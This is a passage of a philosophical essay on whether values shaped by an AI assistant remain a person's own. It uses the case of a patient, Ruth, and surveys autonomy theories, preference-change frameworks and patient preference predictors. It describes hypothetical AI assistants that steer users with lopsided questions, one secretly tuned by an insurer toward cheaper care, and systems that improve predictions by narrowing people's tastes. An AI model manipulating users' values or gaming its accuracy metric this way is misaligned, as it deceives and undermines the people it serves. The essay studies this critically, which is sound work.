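Here *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total rating from version θ, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. This rule avoids adding up different versions' ratings, and it sometimes allows the AI to influence the person. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher that Taylor might become each prefer their own career,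 but both rate staying stuck as worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

However, the rule lets a single dissenting version of a person block everything. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The rule seems too cautious because it forbids these nudges.

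Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energized" in place of "influenced". Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana to exercise, yet no rule based only on the ratings can distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish them, though they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. The missing information presumably includes how the change happens, since conspiracy theories change Bob's preferences by misleading him and exercise doesn't mislead Diana.

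### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

An AI that talks with someone has more to go on than ratings, because it can ask why they have changed. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisors that help people live by their own values. His imagined advisor keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they aspire to be, and gives advice that should narrow the gap. Suppose that a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor mentions the user's wish to give up meat, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang sees three possible explanations:

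1. The advisor's models were wrong from the start.
2. The models were right, but the user's values have really changed.
3. The models are still right, and the user is making excuses or doesn't know their own mind.

An advisor that holds on to a user's old values will fail a user who has changed, but one that accepts whatever the user now says will endorse every excuse. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these approaches the Anchoring Problem. "I never cared about that" suggests a different explanation for the shift than "I no longer care", but people making excuses say both.

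Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user question each other and each must give reasons. The advisor might ask what the user felt when it gave the advice, or whether other commitments once seemed too demanding and later proved manageable. The user has to show that their values have changed, but doesn't have to justify the new ones. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with a clear cause. The advisor never overrules the user's decision, but it can decline to update its models until it hears a convincing account. If the user feels they have betrayed themselves, that suggests the claimed change is an excuse, while feeling distant from the old value suggests the change is real. Lang treats neither feeling as proof. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he was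 right to help.

This is a better procedure than following either the old or the new view, and it could well have helped Ruth while she was capable. If the assistant had noticed the conflict with her emails and asked about it, her answer would be valuable evidence now. But the test is poorly suited to changes that the advisor has caused. It is strictest with abrupt changes, and Ruth's view may have moved a little each week, never enough at once to require an explanation. She might also have explained the change using reasons the assistant had supplied, and the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely explain choices they never made.

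Lang recognises that an advisor may influence the values it is supposed to serve. He worries that users will defer to it because it seems to know them better than they know themselves, so that a false description of someone could come true. He suggests that by default it should stick to facts, stated in ways that bias the user as little as possible. He also argues that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence people, often with less consent and oversight. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands an advisor with no influence, but it doesn't help the advisor tell its own effects from the user's growth, which it must do to judge the user's values reliably. Co-reasoning also requires a user who can reason back, and Ruth now has limited capacity for long discussions. Lang leaves the design of advisors for people in her position to future work.

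### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran would place limits on the influence itself. In Constructive Alignment, their proposal for AI that affects people's preferences, a system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
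- **Reflective endorsement.** The person must approve, looking back, of how things have gone.
- **Bounded influence.** It must not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It must not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

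The fourth constraint treats Bob and Diana differently because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any false beliefs. The constraint would also rule out an assistant that had misled Ruth about her chances on a ventilator. But Ruth could have had all her facts right and still switched from prioritizing a longer life to prioritizing independence.

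Reflective endorsement is less help than it sounds. Kanwal and Tran measure how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, τ, as judged from their preferences at the end, θ<sub>*T*</sub>, and require that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is the amount of regret that the designers will tolerate. Influenced Bob has no regrets, so he passes easily. In fact, the more completely the AI has converted him, the more easily he passes. Derek is a worse case. By Carroll and colleagues' calculations, an AI that serves his final preferences keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years that he hated at the time.

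Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require approval over a period instead of at a single moment. This would protect Derek, who is unhappy almost throughout, but not Bob, who is content from the second step onwards. Adding the initial self's approval would protect Bob, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. It would be more promising to ask for the person's approval after some time away from the AI. If Ruth had stopped using the assistant for two months and still put independence first, her approval would have meant more, although the effect of the conversations could also have outlasted the break.

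Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with their expected preferences under a baseline policy, π<sub>0</sub>:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where *d* measures the distance between the two. They limit both the total of these gaps over time and the gap at each step. They describe the second limit as one on the speed of change, but the formula restricts how far apart the two paths may be at any moment, so it would catch a slow drift as well. Take the earlier example of an assistant that moves someone's view by 0.1 points a week, with 95% of the shift surviving until the next conversation. A limit of half a point would stop it at the sixth conversation.

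However, the formula compares averages, so it can miss influence that pushes in opposite directions. Suppose Ruth is undecided at first, and the assistant amplifies whichever concern she happens to mention in the first week. In half of the possible histories she ends up firmly for independence, and in the other half firmly for longer life. Her average view hardly moves, although the assistant has a large effect on her in every history.

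The limit also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some purposes and a human tutor for education. They concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Ruth's assistant may have influenced her a great deal if the baseline is two years of talking to nobody, but it may have added very little if the baseline is two years of talking to a good palliative care nurse. Deciding which comparison is fair is not a purely technical question.

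### Ruth's emails and her conversations

Dworkin preferred Margo's earlier view because she lost capacity before she came to enjoy her new life. Ruth had capacity throughout the two years, so his argument gives no reason to put her emails first. If anything, it supports relying on the conversations, since a capable person can revise her view of what makes her life good, just as she can replace a directive. The doctors should probably start from the latest view she held while capable.

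As a fixed rule, though, this would mean following Ruth's final preferences, those she held on the last day she was capable of deciding. If the assistant had pushed her towards refusing ventilation, the doctors would be acting on its influence. Following the emails would remove this danger, but it would lock her into what she thought before she had lived with serious illness.

Carroll and colleagues also consider using the preferences a person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This option addresses the worry about Ruth most directly, because it removes the assistant's influence and keeps the effects of her illness. But nobody knows what she would have come to think. Her view might also have been less considered if the assistant was the only one who ever asked her about it.

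The rule that every version of a person must be at least as well off doesn't settle what the doctors should do. The earlier Ruth, who wrote the emails, would object to withholding the ventilator, and the later Ruth would object to using it. In Bob's case, the AI could leave him as he was by doing nothing, but Ruth may die if the doctors do nothing. If the assistant stayed silent, someone else would have to make the same decision, perhaps with less information about her.

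The advice to keep Ruth's options open is more useful if she might recover. A few days on a ventilator could give her the chance to decide for herself. If recovery is very unlikely, the same treatment keeps no option open for her and may simply override her refusal. Ruth may also be awake but confused, and still care about things in the way Jaworska describes. Her doctors would then have a third view to consider, besides those in the emails and the conversations.

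If she is unconscious and unlikely to recover, they are left with a presumption in favour of her later view. Its strength should depend on how she came to hold that view and whether it was her own by the time she lost capacity.

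## When is a value that others shaped still one's own?

Everyone gets their values partly from other people, and Ruth got some of hers from parents, teachers and friends long before she had an assistant. So the assistant's influence alone can't show that the priority she gives to independence isn't hers. Philosophers of autonomy, roughly the capacity to govern oneself, have tried to say which influences would show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions they propose into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the motives a person acts on are her own. Ruth was competent throughout the two years, so the dispute about her is over authenticity.

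To compare the theories, suppose that her conversations went in one of three ways:

- **The informing assistant** told her accurately what life on a ventilator involves and how patients like her tend to fare, and answered whatever else she asked.
- **The steering assistant** said nothing false either, but every week it asked how she was coping at home and almost never what she would do with more time. Nobody planned this.
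- **The cost-cutting assistant** asked the same lopsided questions, but it did so because her insurer had secretly tuned it to favour cheaper care.

In all three versions Ruth ends up with the same view, holds it equally firmly, and approves of it when she thinks it over.

### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known theory in 1971. People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling drug addict, for example, craves the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to act. For Frankfurt, a desire becomes a person's own when he identifies with it, meaning he accepts it as one that may move him.

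Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*, gives a more extreme example. A man who adores his son has a sudden desire to kill him, and it horrifies him. The desire is real, but Frankfurt denies that it gives the man even a weak reason to act. The theory is at its most convincing here, because it explains how someone can have a strong desire that isn't what he wants. Frankfurt regards identifying with a desire as the default, so Ruth could have made her priority her own without ever deliberately approving it.

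For Frankfurt, how a person came by a value makes no difference to whether it is their own. Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they had partly caused them. Frankfurt thinks they become responsible by taking responsibility for what they find in themselves, whatever put it there. He calls the harmony between a person's will and the will they want to have "purely structural", and says that causes outside their control, or even blind chance, could produce it.

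If an addict must approve of his craving before it counts as his own, he seems to need to approve of that approval too, and so on without end. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Gary Watson thought it arbitrary to end this regress with a "decisive commitment", and Frankfurt conceded that his account of such commitments had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt later proposed that a desire is a person's own if he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no inclination to change it. That ends the regress but makes ownership rather easy to achieve, since a skilful manipulator would presumably leave his victims satisfied with the desires he had instilled.

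The approval may also have the same source as the desire. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, recalls the classic example of the "deferential wife", whose socialisation has led her to willingly put her husband's interests before her own. She approves of her deference, but the same socialisation explains her approval. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee that a choice expresses someone's autonomy.

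Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy* (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo), keeps the requirement of identification but adds that the process of identifying must meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his condition that no influence may make this process "in some way alien to the individual". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, such "procedural independence" rules out psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. The deferential wife now fails the test if her conditioning was unacceptable. But the encyclopedia notes that the theory has to spell its conditions out. Otherwise, whether Ruth passes will depend on whether the person applying the test already thinks that steering by questions is innocent or sinister. Vice argues that even people who meet both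 of Dworkin's conditions can lack autonomy.

### An acceptable history

John Christman and Alfred Mele have tried to say what kind of history lets a value count as a person's own. On Christman's 1991 test, a desire fails if the person resisted its development when she attended to it, or would have resisted if she had attended. Her reaction must come from minimally rational reflection, free of self-deception and of anything that impairs her ability to reflect. In later work he frames the test in terms of alienation, so that a value fails if the person would disown it on learning how she got it.

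One test of whether a value is someone's own is whether they still stand by it after learning how they came to hold it. A man who grew up in a strict sect might discover at forty that the elders invented its history to stop members leaving. If he can no longer stand by his convictions, they weren't fully his, but if he takes this in and still thinks the sect's way of life is good, they were. The test is attractive because it lets people differ over which influences they accept, which a fixed list of forbidden methods wouldn't.

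Christman's test is hard to apply to someone who can't answer. Ruth's doctors would have to guess how she would have reacted to the truth about her assistant, which is the same kind of counterfactual they started with. The test could also fail if a thorough manipulator gave his victims both a value and a fondness for the methods he used to instill it. Christman's requirement that reflection be unimpaired should rule out such cases, but only if we can tell changes that impair a person's reflection from changes that merely alter its conclusions.

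Mele compares two cases. Ann, a philosopher, has become devoted to her work through years of her own effort. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up wholeheartedly committed to her new priorities and can't shed them. Her values now have the same structure as Ann's, so Frankfurt's theory treats the two alike. Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own and Beth's new ones aren't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life.

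1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes how theorists respond to cases of manipulation. Some add a historical condition, as Mele does, and others accept that the manipulated person is responsible for what she does. Critics of historical conditions raise the case of a being that came into existence this morning as an exact copy of Ann, with no history. If its values are its own, then a person's values can be her own without a history. If they aren't, it is unclear what the copy lacks that Ann has when she next sits down to work.

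### Autonomy among other people

Feminist philosophers have questioned the picture behind much of this, in which outside influences act on an inner self. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects much of this work. These writers agree that people become and remain autonomous through their relationships, but they disagree about what follows.

Stoljar's view limits which preferences can count as autonomous. She discusses women who took risks with contraception partly because of norms about how women should behave sexually. Many had weighed costs and benefits quite carefully, so they could pass a test that looked only at how they reasoned. Stoljar thinks they still weren't autonomous, because the norms behind their preferences were oppressive. Her view handles the case of the deferential wife more directly than any purely procedural theory. The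 standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that the concept of autonomy is then no longer neutral about how to live and applies only to people whose lives the theorist finds acceptable. A woman who freely enters a convent and vows obedience might not count as autonomous.

Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination means having real freedom and opportunities. Self-governance means choosing in ways that express who one is. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to answer for one's decisions. This division helps with cases where the problem lies outside the person's reasoning. If Ruth feared dependence because she couldn't afford decent care at home, her self-determination was limited whatever her assistant asked her. However, the approach lacks a way to combine the dimensions when a doctor needs a yes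 or no.

Andrea Westlund locates the relational element of autonomy in how a person holds a commitment. In her view, someone is autonomous if she is ready to answer for her commitments when other people challenge them. Suppose two women both put their husbands first. When asked why, one defends it as her idea of a good marriage and takes objections seriously, while the other can only repeat what her husband thinks and doesn't see the question as one for her to answer. Only the second lacks autonomy on this account, so Westlund can explain what is disturbing about extreme deference without condemning everyone who lives for somebody else.

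Westlund's critics worry that her test favours articulate people. It needn't demand eloquence, since a person can show that she takes a challenge seriously without having a theory. A bigger difficulty for Ruth's doctors is that Ruth might answer a challenge with reasons her assistant had supplied. Lang's co-reasoning faced the same difficulty.

### What each theory implies about Ruth

The theories give these verdicts on whether the priority is Ruth's own:

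| Theory | Informing assistant | Steering assistant | Cost-cutting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Gerald Dworkin | Hers | Unclear | Not hers |
| Christman | Hers | Hers, unless she would disown it on learning about the questions | Probably not hers |
| Mele | Hers | Probably hers | Probably hers, though she lacked a fact she needed |
| Stoljar | Depends on the norms behind it | Same | Same |
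| Westlund | Hers if she would answer for it | Same | Same |

Steering and cost-cutting involve the same conversations, so a theory can distinguish them only by considering why the assistant asked what it did. Dworkin can distinguish them because the insurer was manipulating Ruth. Christman can too, because people react to motives. Ruth might not mind learning that her assistant had a habit of asking about home, but be furious to learn that her insurer had paid for the habit. But if she said that the insurer was greedy and she still wanted no ventilator, Christman would have to call the refusal hers.

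Mele's verdict may be the most surprising, because a theory built to handle the most flagrant manipulation turns out to apply much less to the slow kind. Brainwashers bypass a person's judgement, whereas an assistant that asks questions engages it, even if the questions are lopsided. But Mele also thinks that people need the information required to deliberate well in order to be autonomous. Ruth didn't know who had tuned her assistant, and she needed to know that to decide how far to trust it. Her priority might then be her own, while some of the choices she based on it weren't fully autonomous.

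Frankfurt's row is less uniform than it looks, because he distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and takes steps to renew the desire when it fades. If the steering assistant raised independence every Monday, the assistant, rather than Ruth, may have been renewing her desire for it. Evidence that Ruth cared in Frankfurt's sense would come from what she did between conversations, such as arranging her flat so that she could stay in it.

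Stoljar's and Westlund's accounts do not follow the divisions between the three versions. If Ruth put independence first because she had absorbed the idea that old people shouldn't be a burden, Stoljar could find the preference compromised even if the assistant had been perfectly honest. That concern is real, but acting on it would also let doctors overrule an old woman's refusal because they disapproved of her reasons.

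### Sour grapes and new selves

Ruth's assistant wasn't the only thing that changed her. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. A person stops wanting what she can't have because wanting it is frustrating, and she doesn't notice the change. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He suggests that the fox thinks less of what he can't reach, whereas people who plan the change tend to think more of what they can still get.

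He also offers a test. If someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. Ruth passes if a ventilator was available to her and, presumably, if she knew it was. The cost-cutting assistant could have made her preference adaptive by letting a longer life seem less attainable than it was. But serious illness usually takes away independence too. If Ruth came to value independence more as she was losing it, her preference changed in the opposite direction from the fox's.

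The theories also disagree about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes comes to despise them. For Frankfurt, this contempt is the fox's own if he is content with it. Christman would ask whether the fox would give it up if he saw how it arose. Adapted preferences are most suspect when people have adapted to injustice. But many people also build a good life after paralysis or losing their sight by adapting, and doctors who discounted every adapted preference would have to discount theirs.

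L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem. Suppose you could become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what it would be like, and the change would also alter what you care about. Everyone who has done it is delighted, but they judge it by the values they have as vampires. Paul thinks that having a child can be transformative in both ways, and two years of grave illness might be too. Before her illness, Ruth couldn't fully assess the priorities she would have later, and after it she judges them by those same priorities.

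This is awkward for any theory that makes reflection the test, since the experience has changed the person who reflects. It is also awkward for Mele, because pain and weakness can change what someone values without much help from her judgement, yet hardly anyone would say that values she gained through illness belong to somebody else. Perhaps Beth's case offends us partly because another person changed her values, in which case bypassing her judgement isn't the whole explanation.

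Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that in a transformative choice we cannot know, even in principle, which option has the higher expected value for us, and that AI can't fill this gap. The informing assistant could tell Ruth what other ventilated patients have reported, but not how the experience would be for her. If it sounded as though it could predict that, it would be misinforming her.

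### Value change caused by AI

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has turned these questions into a problem for AI designers, which she calls the Value Change Problem. It starts from three claims: human values are malleable, some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. If all three are true, designers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. "Legitimate" here describes how a value changed, not whether the new value is good or whether anyone has the right to speak for the person.

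She bases her argument on three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz, but a recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about it, and after a few weeks Finley is obsessed. All three end up with the same love of jazz, so whatever makes Elsa's change worse must lie in how it came about.

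Ammann's criterion is how far the person determined the process that shaped their values, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case is in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the system served a company's interests and may have worked partly by encouraging compulsive viewing.

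On this test the informing assistant did nothing wrong. The steering assistant resembles Finley's recommender. Ruth could have changed the subject whenever she liked, but she had no reason to think anything needed correcting. The cost-cutting assistant is worse because the insurer hid the one fact that would have prompted her to redirect the conversation. So the ability to change course has to include some knowledge of what one is being steered towards, or it protects very little. Nor is that ability always necessary. Someone who checks into a clinic that won't release him for a month can't stop halfway, but if he chose it knowing what it involved, the change is still his doing.

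Ammann points out that a system that predicts what people want can improve its predictions either by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. Her example is an assistant that does better by narrowing someone's tastes until they always order a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it matters for any surrogate that also talks to the person it represents. A preference predictor that chatted with patients, for example, could become more accurate by simplifying what they wanted. A system scored on something other than accuracy might do better by making people less predictable, but researchers score surrogates on accuracy.

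She worries about preventing legitimate change because she thinks that spelling values out too explicitly can make people less aware of what else might matter to them. An assistant that wrote down Ruth's priorities in the first month and held her to them would influence her too. One that refused to discuss values at all might also influence her, if nobody else was going to raise the subject.

### Influence without a manipulator

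Nobody planned the steering assistant's questions, so it is hard to say that anyone manipulated Ruth. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that even without manipulation, small shifts can build up over many interactions until a person's values no longer fit her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world and decides what to do. They propose, as a basic condition of authenticity, that she must in principle be able to become aware of a shift. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

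They rely partly on Jakesch's writing experiment, where 10% of people noticed the assistant's slant when it agreed with their own opinion, compared with 30% when it didn't. They also cite a study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, who gave people a biased AI to help them classify medical images. Participants kept making the AI's errors after the researchers took it away. The study concerns a skill more than a value, and the researchers tested the effect on only one further task, so it supports the claim that influence can outlast the tool, but not that it changes who someone is.

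How strict the condition is depends largely on what "in principle" means. Anyone who read the transcripts could see how rarely the assistant asked Ruth about having more time, so in principle she could have become aware of the shift. If the condition requires that she actually noticed, much of what everyone learned in childhood fails too. The most useful reading is probably in between, requiring only that she could have noticed with reasonable effort. The transcripts would help her notice, and having someone point out the pattern would help more.

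In a published commentary, Aboodi objects that these value shifts are a problem only when manipulation causes them, and that concern with authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, reply that alienation from one's identity is a problem in its own right. They add that this alienation should particularly worry people in other societies, because language models tend to reflect American values.

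Aboodi's objection about manipulation has some force. People who move to a new city pick up its manners and some of its opinions without noticing, and we don't usually think they have stopped being themselves. Ruth's change also went unnoticed, so the difference would have to be that she would object if she noticed it. That makes the account look a lot like Christman's. But with that amendment, I see no need for the account to require a manipulator, because a person can be dismayed to find that an accident has changed what she cares about.

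Graff reaches a similar conclusion about social media by asking what the party doing the influencing did wrong. Standard theories of manipulation require the manipulator to have a certain intention or attitude, which is hard to find in a company whose algorithm learned by itself what keeps people clicking. In Graff's example, Alice means to spend her free evenings learning French. A platform shows her party photos from her friends until she feels insecure, then advertises a concert, and she buys tickets. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at the same moment, her decision might have been just as poor, but nobody would accuse him of doing anything wrong.

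Graff's explanation is that the platform was negligent. On this account, unless something justifies it, influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. A landlord whose neglected building collapses on the tenants has wronged them even if he didn't mean to. For Graff, autonomy requires that people can respond to good reasons, and that the reasons they act on fit their broader commitments and plans. The concert may be a good reason to go out, but if the platform keeps exploiting Alice's moods, how she spends her evenings will no longer reflect anything she has decided to do with her life.

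This charge applies to the insurer even if no single employee wanted Ruth to refuse a ventilator. The developers of the steering assistant might be at fault too, if they knew that lopsided questions could sway seriously ill people and did nothing. Graff's case is stronger for social media, where companies profit from algorithms that detect and exploit individual weaknesses, than for an assistant with a careless list of questions.

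The negligence view also answers a different question from the one Ruth's doctors face. As Graff points out, we can know that someone wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos without knowing whether the exposure caused the worker's cancer. Similarly, the developers may have wronged Ruth by risking her autonomy even if her priority would have been the same without them. Asking whether the priority coheres with her other commitments helps the doctors more, but it doesn't automatically favour her older emails, because Graff allows that autonomous people revise their commitments in response to new experience.

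### Can endorsement vouch for itself?

Ruth approves of her priority in all three versions. The objection to relying on her approval is that the conversations that produced the priority may also have produced the approval, in which case it isn't independent evidence that the priority is her own. The usual reply is that by this standard nobody's values would be their own, since parents and friends gave us many of our values and also much of the outlook from which we assess them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, so an argument that leaves nobody with values of their own must contain a mistake.

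The reply defeats the objection in its most sweeping form, but a version that comes in degrees survives. Suppose that a new value has an even chance of fitting the rest of what Ruth cares about. If she reflects independently, she might approve of 90% of the values that fit and 30% of those that don't. Her approval then makes the chance that the value fits

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%$$

If the assistant has shaped her standards along with the value, she might approve of 95% of those that fit and 90% of those that don't, and the chance is

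$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.9} \approx 51\%$$

The numbers are invented, but they show that a shared origin matters only to the extent that it makes approval likely whatever the value is. An ordinary upbringing does this only to a limited extent. Children learn from their parents how to argue, and by fifteen many of them use that skill to disagree with their parents. Friends also disagree with one another, so someone with several friends hears objections to what each one says. Some upbringings, perhaps including the deferential wife's, do secure approval in advance, and it doesn't seem absurd to conclude that we learn less from her approval.

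By this measure, Ruth's approval is worth a good deal after talking with the informing assistant, because it gave her facts she could have used to challenge her own view. Her approval is worth less, and equally so, after talking with the steering or cost-cutting assistant, because both asked her the same questions. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, describes another way an AI assistant differs from a friend. Unlike a human assistant, an AI assistant that acts for someone has no position of its own and exists only in relation to the user's position. If a friend had always hated hospitals, Ruth could allow for that when weighing his advice. It would be harder for her to know what to allow for in advice from an assistant that seemed to have no views.

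Frankfurt would reject the whole calculation, because it treats approval as evidence of some further fact about which values are really Ruth's. In his theory there is no such fact, because identifying with a value is what makes it hers. A tainted origin therefore can't make her approval misleading. This view is consistent, and it avoids an endless search for a self that nobody influenced. It also lets us say that the insurer wronged Ruth and that the refusal is still hers, much as a man may truly love a wife he met through someone else's deceit. But it implies that a sufficiently persuasive insurer could give its own preference the full authority of Ruth's, which is difficult to accept when the decision is about a ventilator.

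## Does a correct prediction respect a person's autonomy?

Suppose Ruth's doctors follow a correct prediction that she would refuse a ventilator, and she dies. Her care matched what she would have chosen, but she didn't choose it, and her doctors could have reached the same result by a lucky coin toss. Bioethicists disagree about whether this respects her autonomy. The answer matters because overriding a competent patient's refusal seriously wrongs her, while a doctor may have good reasons to set aside evidence about her.

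### The case for following the prediction

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the P3 to help more patients receive the treatments they want and avoid those they don't. According to the orthodox view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surrogates can still respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity by working out what she would have decided. If so, a more accurate way of predicting her decision also respects her autonomy more, other things being equal.

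In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) distinguish two meanings of "respecting autonomy". The first, which they call respect for liberty, is leaving competent adults free to make their own decisions, wise or not. Nobody can respect an unconscious patient's liberty in this sense. A hospital could avoid interfering with a man knocked unconscious in a car crash by leaving him on a trolley in the corridor, but that would give him no control. The second is helping a person's life to follow their own values and plans. Others can still do this for an unconscious patient, and an accurate prediction may show them how.

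E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler rely on a similar distinction to defend the P3. They imagine a game show in which your spouse guesses your treatment preferences in several medical scenarios, and you win a million dollars if every guess is right. They assume nearly everyone would want the spouse to use whatever method worked best. They also cite a survey in which nearly 80% of patients wanted a predictor used for them if it made surrogates more accurate. Most of these patients wanted it only to inform their families, and 7% of all respondents wanted doctors to follow its prediction over a family's objection.

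The game show makes accuracy all that matters by offering a prize for nothing else. Critics of predictors deny that medicine is like that.

### Evidence about other people

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that the P3 treats a patient's preferences as if statistics determined them, although people form and revise preferences for reasons. He compares this to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus kills a man and the Blue Bus Company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Civil courts normally need only a probability above 50%, yet many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on the 99% figure alone. That figure isn't evidence of what the company did, such as whether it trained its drivers unusually well.

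Jardas and his co-authors reply that a court starts by presuming that the defendant is not liable, so it needs a strong reason to conclude otherwise. In most cases where doctors would use a P3, neither option is medically better, so there is no presumption to overcome. A predictor can also use whatever individual evidence exists. It would rely on statistics alone only for patients who left no record and have no relatives, for whom there is usually no other evidence. This is a good answer for those patients, but for everyone else it depends on doctors letting the family correct the prediction.

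Stephen John, another critic, is more concerned with the patient's own reasons. In his example, Jane is elderly and a devout Catholic, and both facts help to predict what she would want. She might accept her faith as a reason for choosing a treatment but reject her age as one. The defenders answer that the P3 uses her age only as evidence of what she wants. In their own test case, a surrogate can raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75% by entering the patient's place of birth, which she never wanted anyone to consider. They conclude that entering it serves her autonomy and violates only a separate wish about how others decide for her, because the treatment becomes part of her life but the surrogate's reasons for choosing it don't. This is the least convincing step in their defence, since many people would mind being judged by their origins and would see it as something done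 to them.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence convincing against the earlier criticisms but adds one based on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a patient might want every possible treatment out of panic and wish she didn't. Mainz considers this objection at least as strong as the others, though perhaps not strong enough to rule out the P3.

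Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 partly in response to John and Sharadin. They expect its predictions to reflect the patient's own values and reasons instead of her group's, because it would learn from what she said and did.

### Satisfying a preference and making a decision

Personal data don't help with an objection that applies however good the evidence is. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, criticises an argument for the P4 that runs roughly as follows:

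1. Substituted judgment allows surrogates to respect the autonomy of patients who have lost capacity.
2. Respecting their autonomy means choosing what they would choose.
3. To do that, surrogates have to identify the patients' treatment preferences.
4. The P4 identifies those preferences.
5. So using the P4 allows surrogates to respect the patients' autonomy.

Most critics dispute the claim that the P4 can identify preferences. Annoni accepts it for the sake of argument but rejects the first two steps. He thinks a person exercises autonomy by deciding, so a surrogate doesn't respect it merely by delivering the "right" treatment. Huang and Cong, in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, recount his example of a doctor who tricks a patient into taking a placebo. The placebo has the effects she wants, but the doctor has not respected her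 autonomy. If matching a patient's preferences were enough, the trick would be acceptable.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that a competent patient's own choice takes priority and the trick bypasses it. An unconscious patient has no present choice to bypass, so her doctors should look for an advance directive or, failing that, the values she held when she could decide. Following these respects her *former* autonomy. Earp and colleagues think respect comes in degrees, so following values inferred from a patient's emails respects her less than following her own decision, but more than relying only on other people's view of what is best for her.

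They add that if autonomy required explicit consent at the time, it would rule out practices that most bioethicists accept, such as advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions, and emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

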